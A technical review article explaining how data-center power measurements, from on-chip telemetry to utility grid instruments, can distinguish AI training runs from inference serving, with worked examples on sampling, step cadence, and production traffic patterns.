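# Telling AI inference from training by power draw and utilization

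## Training, inference and the places where their power can be measured

Training adjusts an AI model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, by running data through the model in repeated steps. Fine-tuning is further, usually smaller, training of an existing model. Inference, also called serving, runs a finished model to answer requests. Data centers do both training and inference on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. The two often use the same kind of GPU in the same kind of building, but they use electricity differently. In a large training run, thousands of chips speed up and slow down together, often about once a second, while the load from inference depends on what users request. Someone with a power meter and no access to the software may therefore be able to tell which of the two a site is doing, and perhaps how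 much of it. Much depends on where the meter is, how often it takes a reading and who controls it.

### What the chips do

A training step starts with the forward pass, in which each GPU runs its own share of the data through the model and compares the predictions with the right answers. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which is how a small change in each weight would alter the error. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). Next the GPUs exchange and combine their gradients, because each has worked on different data and all must finish the step with the same weights. Finally, the GPUs update the weights. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current flowing into a single GPU and found that the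 weight update is the part of the step that most distinguishes training. It is electrically quieter than the two passes, probably because the chip spends that time moving data to and from memory.

Each GPU must wait for the gradients from all the others before it can begin the next step, so the slowest chip sets the pace for the whole run, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Software can overlap some of the communication with other calculations. The rest causes a dip in power once per step, and the rate at which the steps repeat is the training cadence. In Ko and Zhu's model, from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), the high-power part fills 55 to 80% of each cycle. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new kind of rack power supply, gives the example of a job on 50,000 GPUs whose draw falls from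 35 megawatts (MW) while computing to 7 MW while communicating.

Inference consists only of forward passes, with no backward pass, gradients or weight update. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes its two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill the model reads the whole prompt in one pass and stores intermediate results for later use. In decode it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, running one forward pass for each token and finishing it before starting the next. Prefill is short and heavy on arithmetic, and it draws more power than decode.

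During serving, a big model may need several GPUs to work in step on a single request, which involves some waiting. But separate copies of the model handle different requests and don't need to wait for each other, so Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, expect smaller power swings from inference than from training. Serving software also adds and drops requests at every decode step, so the work per step keeps changing. Kimpson and colleagues conclude from how the software schedules work that serving has no steady cadence, but they did not check this against recorded power traces. Some serving, such as bulk processing of stored requests, may well be regular.

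Lockstep matters because the combined swing of N synchronized loads grows in proportion to N, while the fluctuations of independent loads partly cancel and grow only as √N. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to whole substations, and it also works for chips. The 28 MW swing in the *EasyRider* example comes to 560 watts for each of 50,000 GPUs. If those GPUs swung just as hard but independently, the typical combined swing would be 28 MW divided by √50,000, or about 0.13 MW. If they swung in step within groups of eight, but each group was independent of the others, it would be about 0.35 MW. Real serving chips do not swing this neatly, but the roughly hundredfold gap suggests why an instrument far from the chips might still pick up training. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale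 AI Cluster* (2026) reports that, in practice, when most of a cluster's GPUs work on one training job, their swings add up to swings of the entire data center.

### Power, energy and the sampling rule

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity at a given moment, in watts, and energy is the total it uses over a period, in watt-hours. Suppose the 50,000-GPU job computes for three quarters of every second and communicates for the rest. Its average power is 28 MW, so it uses 28 megawatt-hours in an hour. A serving site that draws a steady 28 MW uses the same amount. An hourly energy total cannot distinguish the two sites, because they differ only in how their power varies within each second.

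Measuring changes in power within a single second requires a meter with a high enough sampling rate and a short enough averaging window. The sampling rate is the number of readings per second. The averaging window is the time over which the meter averages to produce each reading.

A meter that samples too slowly can record a cycle that isn't there. Suppose a load swings smoothly between 10 and 20 MW at 0.9 cycles per second (0.9 hertz, or Hz), and a meter takes one instantaneous reading per second. The load completes nine tenths of a cycle between readings, so each reading falls a tenth of a cycle earlier in the swing than the last. Starting from a peak, the meter records 20, 19, 16.5, 13.5, 11 and 10 MW, then climbs back through the same values. The record shows a ten-second cycle (0.1 Hz) instead of the real one, an error called aliasing. To avoid it, the meter must take more than two readings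 per cycle, which here means more than 1.8 per second. Half the sampling rate is known as the Nyquist frequency, and a record can correctly show only cycles slower than that.

Aliasing has produced false readings on a real grid. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) describes how the load of a large cryptocurrency-mining data center in Texas began to oscillate in October 2024. A grid instrument reporting 30 times a second showed an oscillation of about 7.5 Hz and 25 MW from peak to trough. A faster recorder at the same place showed about 23 Hz and 50 MW. The lower frequency is roughly what the rule predicts, since 30 minus 23 is 7. Filtering inside the slower instrument halved the measured amplitude.

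Averaging reduces the measured swing in power, and taking readings more often does not restore it. If each reading averages over τ seconds, the readings preserve only |sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)| of the swing of a cycle with frequency f. For the 0.9 Hz load, a window of 0.1 seconds preserves 99% of the swing, 0.5 seconds preserves 70% and one second preserves only 11%. At exactly 1 Hz, a one-second window removes the swing entirely because every reading averages over one complete cycle.

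If a power record is good enough, an analyst can compute its frequency spectrum, which shows how much of the variation occurs at each rate of repetition. Regular repetition produces a narrow peak, called a spectral line. A training run with a steady cadence of 0.9 Hz produces a line at that frequency, while irregular serving spreads its variation over a broad range.

### From the chip to the grid

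Electricity travels from the grid connection to a GPU through the site's distribution equipment and usually a battery-backed supply that bridges outages, then through the rack's power supply and the regulators on the circuit board. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026) trace this path in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* and note that equipment along it can absorb fluctuations before they reach the grid. Cooling and electrical losses add to the site's power draw. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness, the site's total energy divided by the energy that goes to its computing equipment. At values of 1.1 to 1.2, between 9 and 17% of the site's energy does not reach that equipment. A meter further from the chips therefore includes more power unrelated to their work.

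| Measuring point | Typical readings | Usual owner | Could the operator alter the reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip telemetry | About 10 new values a second, often read once a second | Site operator or cloud provider | Yes, in software |
| Current probe on a GPU's supply cable | Millions a second | An auditor | Not if the auditor secures the probe |
| Rack or facility meter | About 2 to 20 a second in proposals for inspection | Operator, or an inspector under an agreement | Yes, unless the inspector owns and seals it |
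| Billing meter | One energy total every 15 to 60 minutes | Utility | Only by tampering |
| SCADA, the utility's routine monitoring | One every 1 to 5 seconds | Utility | No |
| Synchrophasor unit | 30, 60 or 120 a second | Utility | No |
| Waveform recorder | Thousands to tens of thousands a second, mostly after a disturbance | Utility | No |

On-chip telemetry is the most detailed source and the easiest to falsify. Rahman and Tajdari record nine quantities once a second, including power, temperature, memory in use and GPU utilization (here, the chip's own figure for how busy it is). The readings pass through software that the site's operator controls, so they count as evidence against that operator only if the hardware prevents anyone from disabling, altering or faking them. A cloud company monitoring a customer who rents its GPUs can trust the readings more, because the customer does not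 control the underlying machine.

Telemetry also has limits as a power meter. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's power sensor supplies new values at roughly 10 Hz. But NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) states that on most recent GPUs the standard power reading is a one-second average, which hides a pattern that repeats every second. An instantaneous reading is also available, but whoever collects the data has to request it.

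A current probe does not rely on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped theirs around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200 and took 10 million readings a second. The probe responds only to changes in current faster than about 34 Hz, so it captures the workload's rapid fluctuations in fine detail but does not show how many watts the GPU draws. Each probe covers one GPU and needs physical access to the machine, and the two researchers expect that a regulator would have to monitor it on site continuously.

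Kimpson and colleagues therefore prefer a meter on the power feed of a rack or a whole facility, owned by an inspector and housed in a tamper-evident casing. The operator then cannot change the reading but still controls everything behind the meter, including which jobs run, what else shares the feed, and any batteries that even out the load. Many operators have reason to install such batteries to help the grid, whether or not they are inspected.

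The same reservation applies to every instrument the utility owns, though the instruments differ considerably in how fast a change they can resolve. A SCADA system that reports once a second can show nothing faster than 0.5 Hz, so it misses the cadence of many training runs. Chaudhary and colleagues use it to look for slower movements that several substations share. Synchrophasor units are better suited to a cadence near 1 Hz because, as Chatterjee and colleagues explain, the international standard guarantees their accuracy up to 2 Hz for one class of device and 5 Hz for the other. Raising the reporting rate does not extend those limits. Waveform recorders capture the voltage and current waveforms directly and can show much faster changes, but they produce so much data that utilities mostly let them record only when a disturbance triggers them.

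### Who wants to know, and what counts as an answer

Governments that agree to limit training would want to check on one another. One goal in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) is to verify that known chips are not carrying out a large training run. They doubt that power readings alone could prove this against a well-resourced state, although temporary access to the operator's code would help. The "no" in the table's last rows is also less reliable in that setting, because a utility may answer to the government being inspected. They also regard monitoring of inference as critical to many other goals. Analysts who want to know how many users a company can serve must first separate serving from training. Grid planners have a more immediate concern, because training draws nearly constant power from hour to hour but swings violently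 within each minute, whereas serving rises and falls with the day and the week. Some grid operators have already drafted limits. The Texas operator's proposal, which Chatterjee and colleagues summarize, would forbid repeated changes of more than 10 MW within five seconds.

These groups are asking two different questions: which activity a site is running, and how much it is serving. The evidence for the first is mainly the shape of the power signal over time, which an observer can look for without knowing how efficient the chips are. The second depends on the level of power and on how much work the chips do per unit of energy, and outsiders rarely know the latter. In one test by Vellaisamy and colleagues, energy per output token fell about tenfold on the same chip and model when the answers grew from 10 tokens to 512.

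A related problem is working out how much undeclared computation a power trace could hide, since the link between power and work can be loose. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate that in the worst case a trace from NVIDIA A100 GPUs cannot rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The bound falls to 0.059 times that capacity under the strictest conditions they consider, which include letting the inspector rerun the declared work.

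Two rates measure how well a method answers the first question: the detection rate, which is the share of training it correctly flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of other work it wrongly flags. Neither means much alone, since a method that flags everything detects all training. Most methods produce a score and flag whatever exceeds a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to choose a low threshold and accept false alarms, and a cloud provider to choose a high one to avoid falsely accusing paying customers.

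A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues judge power in five-minute windows. A day has 288 of these, so a 1% false-alarm rate would flag a site that is not training about three times a day if each window counted separately. False alarms can also make up a large share of all flags when few sites are training. If 10 of 1,000 sites are training, and a method with a 96% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate judges each site once, it will flag about ten sites that are training and about ten that are not.

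## How power behaves during training runs

Power draw during training appears steady from hour to hour but swings sharply within each minute. The evidence for the swings is much stronger, because several groups have published power traces with ten readings a second. The evidence for steady hourly averages comes mostly from indirect figures from Meta's 2024 Llama 3 run.

### Within a training step

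*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public collection of power measurements from training. It recorded each GPU's power every tenth of a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs, mostly on four NVIDIA GPUs at a time. The paper treats fine-tuning as a stand-in for training in general because it has the same forward pass, backward pass and weight update as training from scratch. The traces show a power cycle for each training step, with shorter cycles inside it. A step's data often does not fit in a GPU's memory all at once, so the GPU processes it in several small batches and adds up the gradients before updating the weights. Each small batch starts with a short burst of high power in the forward pass, followed by a longer and more uneven stretch in the backward pass. The newer H100 and H200 chips had shorter and more regular steps than the older ones, with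 higher power and steeper changes. However, four GPUs in one machine hardly have to wait for a network, unlike those in a large run.

In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured power draw on up to 64 GPUs. They used a supercomputer at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado, where each node (server) has four H100 GPUs and two CPUs and can draw up to 3.52 kW. Software read the chips' built-in power sensors every 0.1 seconds. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, on 2 to 16 nodes, trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on 1 to 16 nodes, and ran inference with Llama 3 70B on one node.

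During fine-tuning, power rose and fell with the training steps at every node count, and the swings were larger on more nodes. Both the average power and its standard deviation grew in proportion to the number of nodes. From 2 to 16 nodes, the standard deviation grew eightfold. It would have grown less than threefold if the nodes had fluctuated independently, so their power was evidently rising and falling together. But the standard deviation covers whole runs, including the start-up and test phases that all nodes share, so it does not isolate the fluctuations that follow the training steps.

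Stable Diffusion's power draw varied more, ranging from about 12 to 48 kW on 16 nodes, or 21 to 85% of the nodes' combined maximum. The swings were widest in the evaluation phases, when the run stopped adjusting weights and generated test images, which is technically inference.

Inference drew about as much power as training, but its power varied differently over time. When requests arrived at a steady rate, the node's power levelled off near 2.8 kW, 80% of its maximum, at about 25 prompts a second, with some sudden drops. Vercellino and colleagues then scaled up their measurements in a simulation. With every node busy, a site doing training and fine-tuning drew at most 73% of its rated power, and an inference site drew 80%. High power draw therefore does not indicate training. The comparison is loose because the models and the numbers of nodes differed.

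*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, includes a power trace that is the closest thing to a public record of a production-scale run. The trace comes from racks of H100 servers during a large training job. GPU power ran close to the chip's rated maximum while the GPUs computed and could fall close to idle while they exchanged gradients. Most of the variation lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz. Vercellino and colleagues criticize the trace for giving power only on a relative scale and lasting just a few minutes, so it cannot show how many megawatts the job drew or how its power changed over hours.

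The trace also does not establish how often power dips during training. *EasyRider*, a Stanford paper, used a trace based on the same one and found its largest dips about 22 seconds apart. That spacing puts a peak in the spectrum at 0.045 Hz, well below the band that Choukse and colleagues give. Both findings can be right, because a short, sharp dip that recurs every 22 seconds also produces peaks at multiples of 0.045 Hz, and smaller dips may recur faster. Neither paper explains the 22-second dips.

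Llama 3's training steps were probably slow too. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), does not state how long a step took, but its other figures allow an estimate. For most of the training, each step put about 16.8 million tokens through a model with 405 billion weights. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a step needed about 4.1 × 10¹⁹ operations. The run used up to 16,384 H100s, each averaging 400 trillion operations a second, or 6.6 × 10¹⁸ in total. At that rate, a step would have taken about six seconds, a cadence of 0.16 Hz. In a stage that used 8,192 GPUs for the same batch, a step would have taken nearly 12 seconds. Meta also raised the batch size twice early in the run, from 4 million to 8 million and then 16 million tokens, and each doubling would roughly double the step time on the same chips.

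As a rule of thumb, training power swings about once a second, but the rate can change during a run. Krajacic and colleagues give a range of 0.05 to 1 Hz for the main swing and note that a faster ripple of 5 to 30 Hz can appear during its high-power part. They distinguish three typical shapes: high power with brief dips for synchronization, bursts of computing separated by short idle gaps, and a plain square wave. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports large step changes every few seconds at facility scale and no similar pattern from inference. This does not always hold, because Wang and colleagues found a repeating pattern in inference too when they kept a fixed number of requests running.

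### A model of the cycle

Grid engineers need a load they can feed into simulations, and measured ones are scarce. Ko and Zhu built a simple substitute in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. Their model splits each step into a high-power and a low-power phase. Step number i lasts

T = 1 / (f₀(1 + ξ)) seconds,

where f₀ is the run's cadence and ξ is a random deviation drawn afresh for each step. The high-power phase takes up a fraction r of the step. If P is the run's nominal power while computing, the two levels are

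P(1 + Δ₁) in the high phase and P(1 − Δ₂) in the low phase,

where Δ₁ averages zero and Δ₂ averages 0.3. Both vary a little from step to step, and a small, fast random term is added to each level.

A training run might draw 100 MW while computing, with a cadence of 1 Hz and a high phase that fills 70% of each step. Leaving out the random terms, it draws 100 MW for 0.7 seconds and 70 MW for 0.3 seconds of each step, an average of 91 MW. The average would be 86.5 MW with a high phase of 55%, and 94 MW with 80%. Whatever the split, the grid has to absorb a 30 MW drop and a 30 MW rise every second.

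A standard formula for square waves, which Krajacic and colleagues also use, gives the strength of the resulting spectral lines. If the load swings by S from peak to trough and is high for a fraction r of the time, the line at h times the cadence has an amplitude of (2S / hπ) × |sin(hπr)|. For the 100 MW run, this gives 15.5 MW at 1 Hz, 9.1 MW at 2 Hz and 2.0 MW at 3 Hz. The 1 Hz line would be 18.9 MW if the high phase filled 55% of the step and 11.2 MW if it filled 80%.

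Ko and Zhu took some of the model's numbers from published work and assumed the rest:

| Quantity | Value in the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence | 0.5 to 1.5 Hz, fixed for each run | Grid monitoring reports that link AI sites to oscillations near 1 Hz |
| Variation in step length | Standard deviation of 10% | A published study of variability among GPUs |
| High-power share of a step | 55 to 80% | Studies of GPU activity |
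| Drop during synchronization | 30% on average | Power measurements of language models in cloud data centers |
| Fast variation within a phase | 2 to 5% when high, 1 to 3% when low | Assumption that computing is the noisier phase |
| Largest run's share of the site's AI load | 90% | Estimate, partly from talks with data center developers |

The size of the drop matters most, and published figures disagree about it most. Krajacic and colleagues use 50% for their standard square wave, while the example in *EasyRider* uses 80%. An 80% drop would lower the average of the 100 MW run to 76 MW and raise its 1 Hz line to 41 MW. Some of the disagreement probably comes from real differences between runs, such as how much of the communication overlaps with computing. The measuring point also matters, because the same dip is a smaller percentage of a whole site's load than of a chip's.

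The evidence for the 55 to 80% range is weaker than the table suggests. One source, *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), recorded how busy the processors in 2,048 GPUs were while training a model with 123 billion weights, but that activity does not determine power exactly. Ko and Zhu also cite *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024), which covers a single server with eight H100s. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) reuses the data from that server and gives the reading interval as five minutes, far too long to show how a one-second cycle divides into phases.

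The 10% variation in step length can spread a spectral line into a hump. If each step is independently 10% too long or too short, the timing errors add up, and after about 25 steps the cycle has typically drifted by half a period. Steps in a real run may be steadier, since the 10% figure does not come from timing successive training steps.

Ko and Zhu could not test the model against measurements from a whole facility, because operators keep those private. They compared its output by eye with traces published by Google and others, and found similar shapes but different dominant frequencies. Researchers at Amazon's cloud division and Meta reviewed the results and judged them consistent with their own experience. These checks support the general shape of the model's output, but citing the model as evidence that training shows up at 1 Hz would be circular, because Ko and Zhu assumed that frequency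 based on grid recordings.

### Starts, checkpoints and failures

A training job starts below full power. In the runs at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, fine-tuning jobs spent about three minutes loading the model and data before the training steps began. Wang and colleagues saw two fairly flat power levels during start-up, one as the program launched and another as it prepared the GPUs. After that, all the chips start work together. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026) put the resulting power ramps at tens to hundreds of megawatts per second for the largest jobs in *From Barrier to Bridge*, a position paper on data centers and the grid. They expect similar ramps when a run pauses to save its state or recovers from a fault.

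Meta's Llama 3 paper reports fluctuations on the order of tens of megawatts when a job starts or stops, or when all GPUs wait for the same thing. That must have been most of the load. The 16,384 GPUs sat in 2,048 servers, and at 10.2 kW each, the rating of NVIDIA's comparable server, they would have drawn 21 MW at most. (*EasyRider* gives Llama 3 as an instance of its 50,000-GPU job, but Meta's own count is far lower.)

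Checkpointing saves a run's weights and other data at intervals, so that a failure loses only the work done since the last save. In the traces of Wang and colleagues, computing largely stopped during each save, and power fell to near the level of a GPU that is on but doing little work. Their main tests saved after every 1 to 16 steps, so these drops were far more frequent than they would be in production. In large clusters, according to Uptime Institute, power drops steeply during a save and shoots back up tens of seconds later.

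That duration fits what Meta disclosed about its storage. Each GPU had up to 4 GB to save, so a save across the whole run was at most about 66 terabytes. The storage system could sustain 2 terabytes a second and peak at 7, so the largest possible save would take 9 to 33 seconds. The GPUs may not have had to wait for the whole save, and Meta was trying to shorten the pauses while saving more often.

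Failures are less regular and last longer. Over 54 days of the Llama 3 run, Meta counted 466 interruptions, about one every 2.8 hours. Only 47 were planned. Known or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the rest, and GPU faults were the largest group. Because training is synchronous, one broken GPU can force the entire job to restart. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, so the average loss per interruption was less than 17 minutes, including time spent repeating work.

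A serving site would rarely behave this way, since a broken server normally takes down only the copy of the model it was running. Repeated drops of most of a site's load, at irregular times and with recovery within minutes, are therefore a useful hint that the site is running one big job. Instruments too slow to detect the training cadence can still detect these drops. Meta's figures are for 2024 hardware and software, and later clusters may fail more or less often.

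### Hours and weeks

Differences between training steps barely change the average power over an hour. In Ko and Zhu's model, the average power of a single step varies by about 4 MW for a 100 MW run that takes about one step per second. An hour contains about 3,600 steps, so if they vary independently, the hourly average varies by less than 0.1 MW.

Steady power draw during training is below the equipment's rated power. Newkirk and colleagues combined readings from the eight-GPU server with public benchmark results from larger systems. Even demanding training jobs averaged no more than 76% of each server's rated 10.2 kW, or about 7.8 kW, and the highest reading on the single server was 8.4 kW. Multiplying the number of chips at a site by their rated power would therefore overstate the site's draw, even with every chip busy.

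Interruptions change the hourly average power more than anything within a training step does. If the 466 interruptions in the Llama 3 run fell at random, about 30% of hours contained at least one. A 17-minute outage that cut power by 80% would lower that hour's average by about 23%. An hourly record of the run would then be mostly flat, with frequent dips, and daily averages would be smoother. Neither the Llama 3 paper nor Choukse et al. includes a power record long enough to check this.

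Slower drifts are small by comparison. Meta noticed that Llama 3's throughput, the data it processed per second, varied by 1 to 2% over the day because higher midday temperatures affected the GPUs' clock speeds. Each step would have lengthened by the same percentage, shifting a 1 Hz spectral line by 0.01 to 0.02 Hz. Meta did not report whether power changed too. At a facility meter, the extra power used for cooling on a hot afternoon might well hide any small fall in the chips' draw.

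Meta found that a single slow chip could hold up thousands of others while appearing to work normally, and it built software to find such chips. While the other chips wait, the low-power part of each training step gets longer, so the power cycle slows and average power should fall without a visible outage. Meta did not report in its paper how large the effect was.

All of this applies to one long run that fills a cluster. A site that trains many small models can look different. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a 10 MW data center running a mix of short training and fine-tuning jobs, with job timing based on records from a Chinese AI laboratory. Load rose after 8 in the morning and peaked after 4 in the afternoon, following the working habits of the people submitting jobs. When jobs occupied 40% of the nodes on average over the year, peak power was 2.06 times the mean, compared with 2.04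 times for their simulated inference site at the same average occupancy.

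## How power behaves when a model serves users

A serving site's GPUs have work only when requests arrive, so its load depends on human activity even more directly than the load at a site full of short training jobs. Requests arrive irregularly from second to second, but their volume rises and falls over the day. The site's power can vary far less than its traffic.

### From a request to a change in power

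Prefill is limited by how fast the GPU can calculate, while decode is limited mainly by how fast the model's weights and stored intermediate results arrive from memory. Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026), in *From Servers to Sites*, put prefill at 80 to 90% of a GPU's rated power and decode at 40 to 60%. They measured power four times a second on servers with eight A100s or eight H100s, using seven models and request rates from one every eight seconds to four a second. On a lightly loaded H100, power jumped when a request arrived, stayed level while the model wrote the answer, and dropped when it finished.

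Under heavier traffic, answers overlap because serving software adds and removes requests at every decode step (continuous batching). A GPU may be reading one user's prompt while it writes answers for thirty others. Wilkins and colleagues found that power depended mainly on how many requests were active and whether new ones had just entered, until the chip reached its limit. Their statistical fit needed 8 to 12 power levels for each combination of chip, model and setup, so using one level for reading prompts and another for writing answers would be too simple.

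Decode steps repeat many times a second, but the changing batch alters the length and power of each one. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that answer lengths in traffic on Alibaba's cloud mostly follow an exponential distribution. Under that distribution, a request that has already produced 500 tokens is no more likely to finish at the next token than one that has just begun. Because of this, requests leave the batch at irregular times and never all start again together, whereas the chips in a training run start every step together.

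In *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2024) ran the same prompt three times in a row on each of five models. Each time, power spiked during prefill, often above the GPU's rated maximum, and then settled at a lower, steady level. Longer prompts and larger batches raised the spike, while longer answers extended the steady part without changing its level. The spikes were evenly spaced because of the test's schedule, and real traffic lacks that regularity.

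Some operators run prefill and decode on separate GPUs. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) reports that the decode GPUs then draw nearly constant power. The finding comes from a single server with NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, and the paper says other generations should behave the same way.

A long prompt may need little prefill, because serving software keeps intermediate results and reuses them when a new prompt begins with the same text. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a platform for AI agents (programs that call a model repeatedly to complete a task) at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The median prompt had 70,026 tokens and the median answer had 188, but the software already had results for a median of 98.1% of the prompt. A prompt with the median length and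 the median share of reused results would need prefill for only about 1,300 tokens. In the sessions that demanded the most work, decode took 76% of the processing time. Serving GPUs may therefore spend most of their busy time in decode, the lighter phase, even when prompts are very long.

### What production traffic looks like

Early research on serving often borrowed request patterns from other cloud services. *BurstGPT* (2024) showed that real language-model traffic was much burstier, so the borrowed patterns were misleading. Larger records followed. Vercellino and colleagues describe a public dataset from Microsoft's Azure cloud. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) released a year of requests to Chutes, a company that hosts thousands of models. *FineServe* (2026) adds traffic from a global marketplace for models.

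| Record | Period | Requests | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BurstGPT* | 4 months | 5.29 million, 2 models | Much burstier than older cloud records |
| Azure dataset | 9 days | More than 44 million | Daily cycle with bursts |
| Alibaba, from Xiang and colleagues | 4 months | 3.54 billion, 12 models | Afternoon peak, early-morning low |
| Chutes, from Nixon and colleagues | April 2025 to April 2026 | 6.12 billion, 9,174 models | Peak on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC), lower at night and on weekends |
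| Ant Group, from Zheng and colleagues | 2 weeks | 11.7 million, a sample | Weekday nights at 17.6% of the daytime rate, lower on weekends |

The Ant Group figure means that about 5.7 requests arrived during the day for each one at night. Traffic also changes over months. On Chutes, daily requests rose through mid-2025, peaked in late summer and fall, and then declined. Over the year, prompts became longer and answers became shorter. A change in a site's average power from one season to the next therefore does not necessarily mean that the operator has switched it to training.

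The standard measure of burstiness is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by the average gap. It equals 1 if requests arrive independently at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). Xiang and colleagues often found values above 1, but burstiness varied by model and day. Requests to Alibaba's largest general model were bursty on Monday and Tuesday and steady on Thursday and Friday, while requests to a role-playing model stayed steady for a whole day. In the workload they broke down by customer, a few large customers caused most of the bursts.

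These bursts change power less than they change the arrival rate. One of the Alibaba models received 2.1 billion requests in a month, or about 800 a second. If they arrived as a Poisson process, the number arriving in any one second would typically vary by √800, about 28, or 3.5%. But power depends more on how many requests are active than on how many arrive. If each request takes ten seconds, about 8,000 are active at once, and that number typically varies by √8,000, about 89, or 1.1%. Real traffic would vary more, because it is burstier than a Poisson process and each site handles only part of it, but the variation still has no fixed period.

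### Traffic, utilization and power

When requests fall, GPU utilization (the share of time the GPUs are busy) and power draw can fall much less. In an Ant Group cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs, requests on weekday nights fell by 82% from their daytime level, but GPU utilization fell only from 74.8% to 61.4%, and GPU power stayed at 80% of its daytime level. (The 80% may instead refer to the two-week peak, in which case power fell even less.) These figures are the best public evidence of how weakly power can follow traffic.

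The power that idle equipment draws explains part of the gap. Mughees and colleagues put the power of an idle AI facility at 20 to 25% of its full load. Suppose a site draws 25% when idle and the rest grows in proportion to requests. If requests fall to 17.6% of full load, power falls to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.176, or 38%. A 5.7-fold change in traffic would then produce a 2.6-fold change in power. The Ant Group cluster's power changed by a factor of 1.25 at most, so idle power cannot explain the whole gap.

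Another likely cause is that the GPU must read the model's weights from memory at each decode step, whether the batch contains one request or fifty. Fewer requests make the batch smaller, but the chip may stay busy almost as much of the time. The night-time requests may also have needed more work each, and the cluster may have been doing other work that the request sample does not cover.

The number of requests is a poor measure of work. Two models on the Ant Group platform, Kimi K2.7 Code and GLM 5.1, each received about 9% of requests, yet one typically occupied 13 times as many GPUs as the other. The average request can also change during the day. For one Alibaba model, prompts were 13% longer in the afternoon than at midnight, while answers were 18% shorter.

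The number of open sessions is even less informative about how busy the chips are. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analyzed a day of traffic from three agent products and found that sessions spend far more time idle than running. In Microsoft's Deep Research agent, the model was working for only 5.6% of the time between a session's first and last calls, according to *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026). If the software keeps each session's stored results in memory for that whole time, GPU memory can be full of users' data while the chips have little to do.

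The rest of the server flattens the daily curve further. Patel and colleagues found that GPUs accounted for about 60% of server power in one production cluster. If GPUs had the same share at Ant Group during the day and the other components drew constant power, a 20% fall in GPU power would lower server power by only 12%. A shallow daily curve at the facility meter therefore doesn't prove that the site is training.

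Other estimates show larger swings in power. Wilkins and colleagues simulated a 240-server site with traffic based on a day of Azure requests from coding tools, and its peak power was 1.19 times its average. Vercellino and colleagues simulated an inference site where more than half the servers were idle on average, and the ratio was 2.04. How much spare capacity an operator keeps, and whether it turns idle servers off, probably affect the ratio as much as the traffic does.

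### Ten thousand chips, in step and out of step

Over seconds, the contrast with training comes from lockstep, but real chips can fall anywhere between perfect lockstep and full independence. Suppose each of N chips varies around its average power with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two chips is ρ. The standard deviation of their total power is

σ × √(N + N(N − 1)ρ).

The standard deviation of total power is σN if the chips run in lockstep (ρ = 1) and σ√N if they vary independently (ρ = 0). The table applies the formula to 10,000 chips that each average 500 watts with a standard deviation of 200 watts, for an average total of 5 MW.

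| How the chips vary | Standard deviation of the total | Share of average power |
|---|---|---|
| All in lockstep | 2 MW | 40% |
| Every two chips correlated at 1% | 0.20 MW | 4% |
| In lockstep within servers of eight, servers independent | 0.057 MW | 1.1% |
| All independent | 0.020 MW | 0.4% |

Even a correlation of 1%, too weak to notice between two chips, makes the total swing ten times as large as with independent chips.

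The study by Patel and colleagues remains the main public comparison of production clusters. Microsoft's engineers measured the power of whole rows of racks every two seconds. Training power changed by up to 37.5% of the rows' power capacity within two seconds, and inference power by up to 9%. Even over 40 seconds, inference power never rose by more than 11.8%. Prefill spikes on different servers rarely coincided, because requests arrived at different times. Readings two seconds apart cannot capture power cycles faster than 0.25 Hz, so the training figure may be too low.

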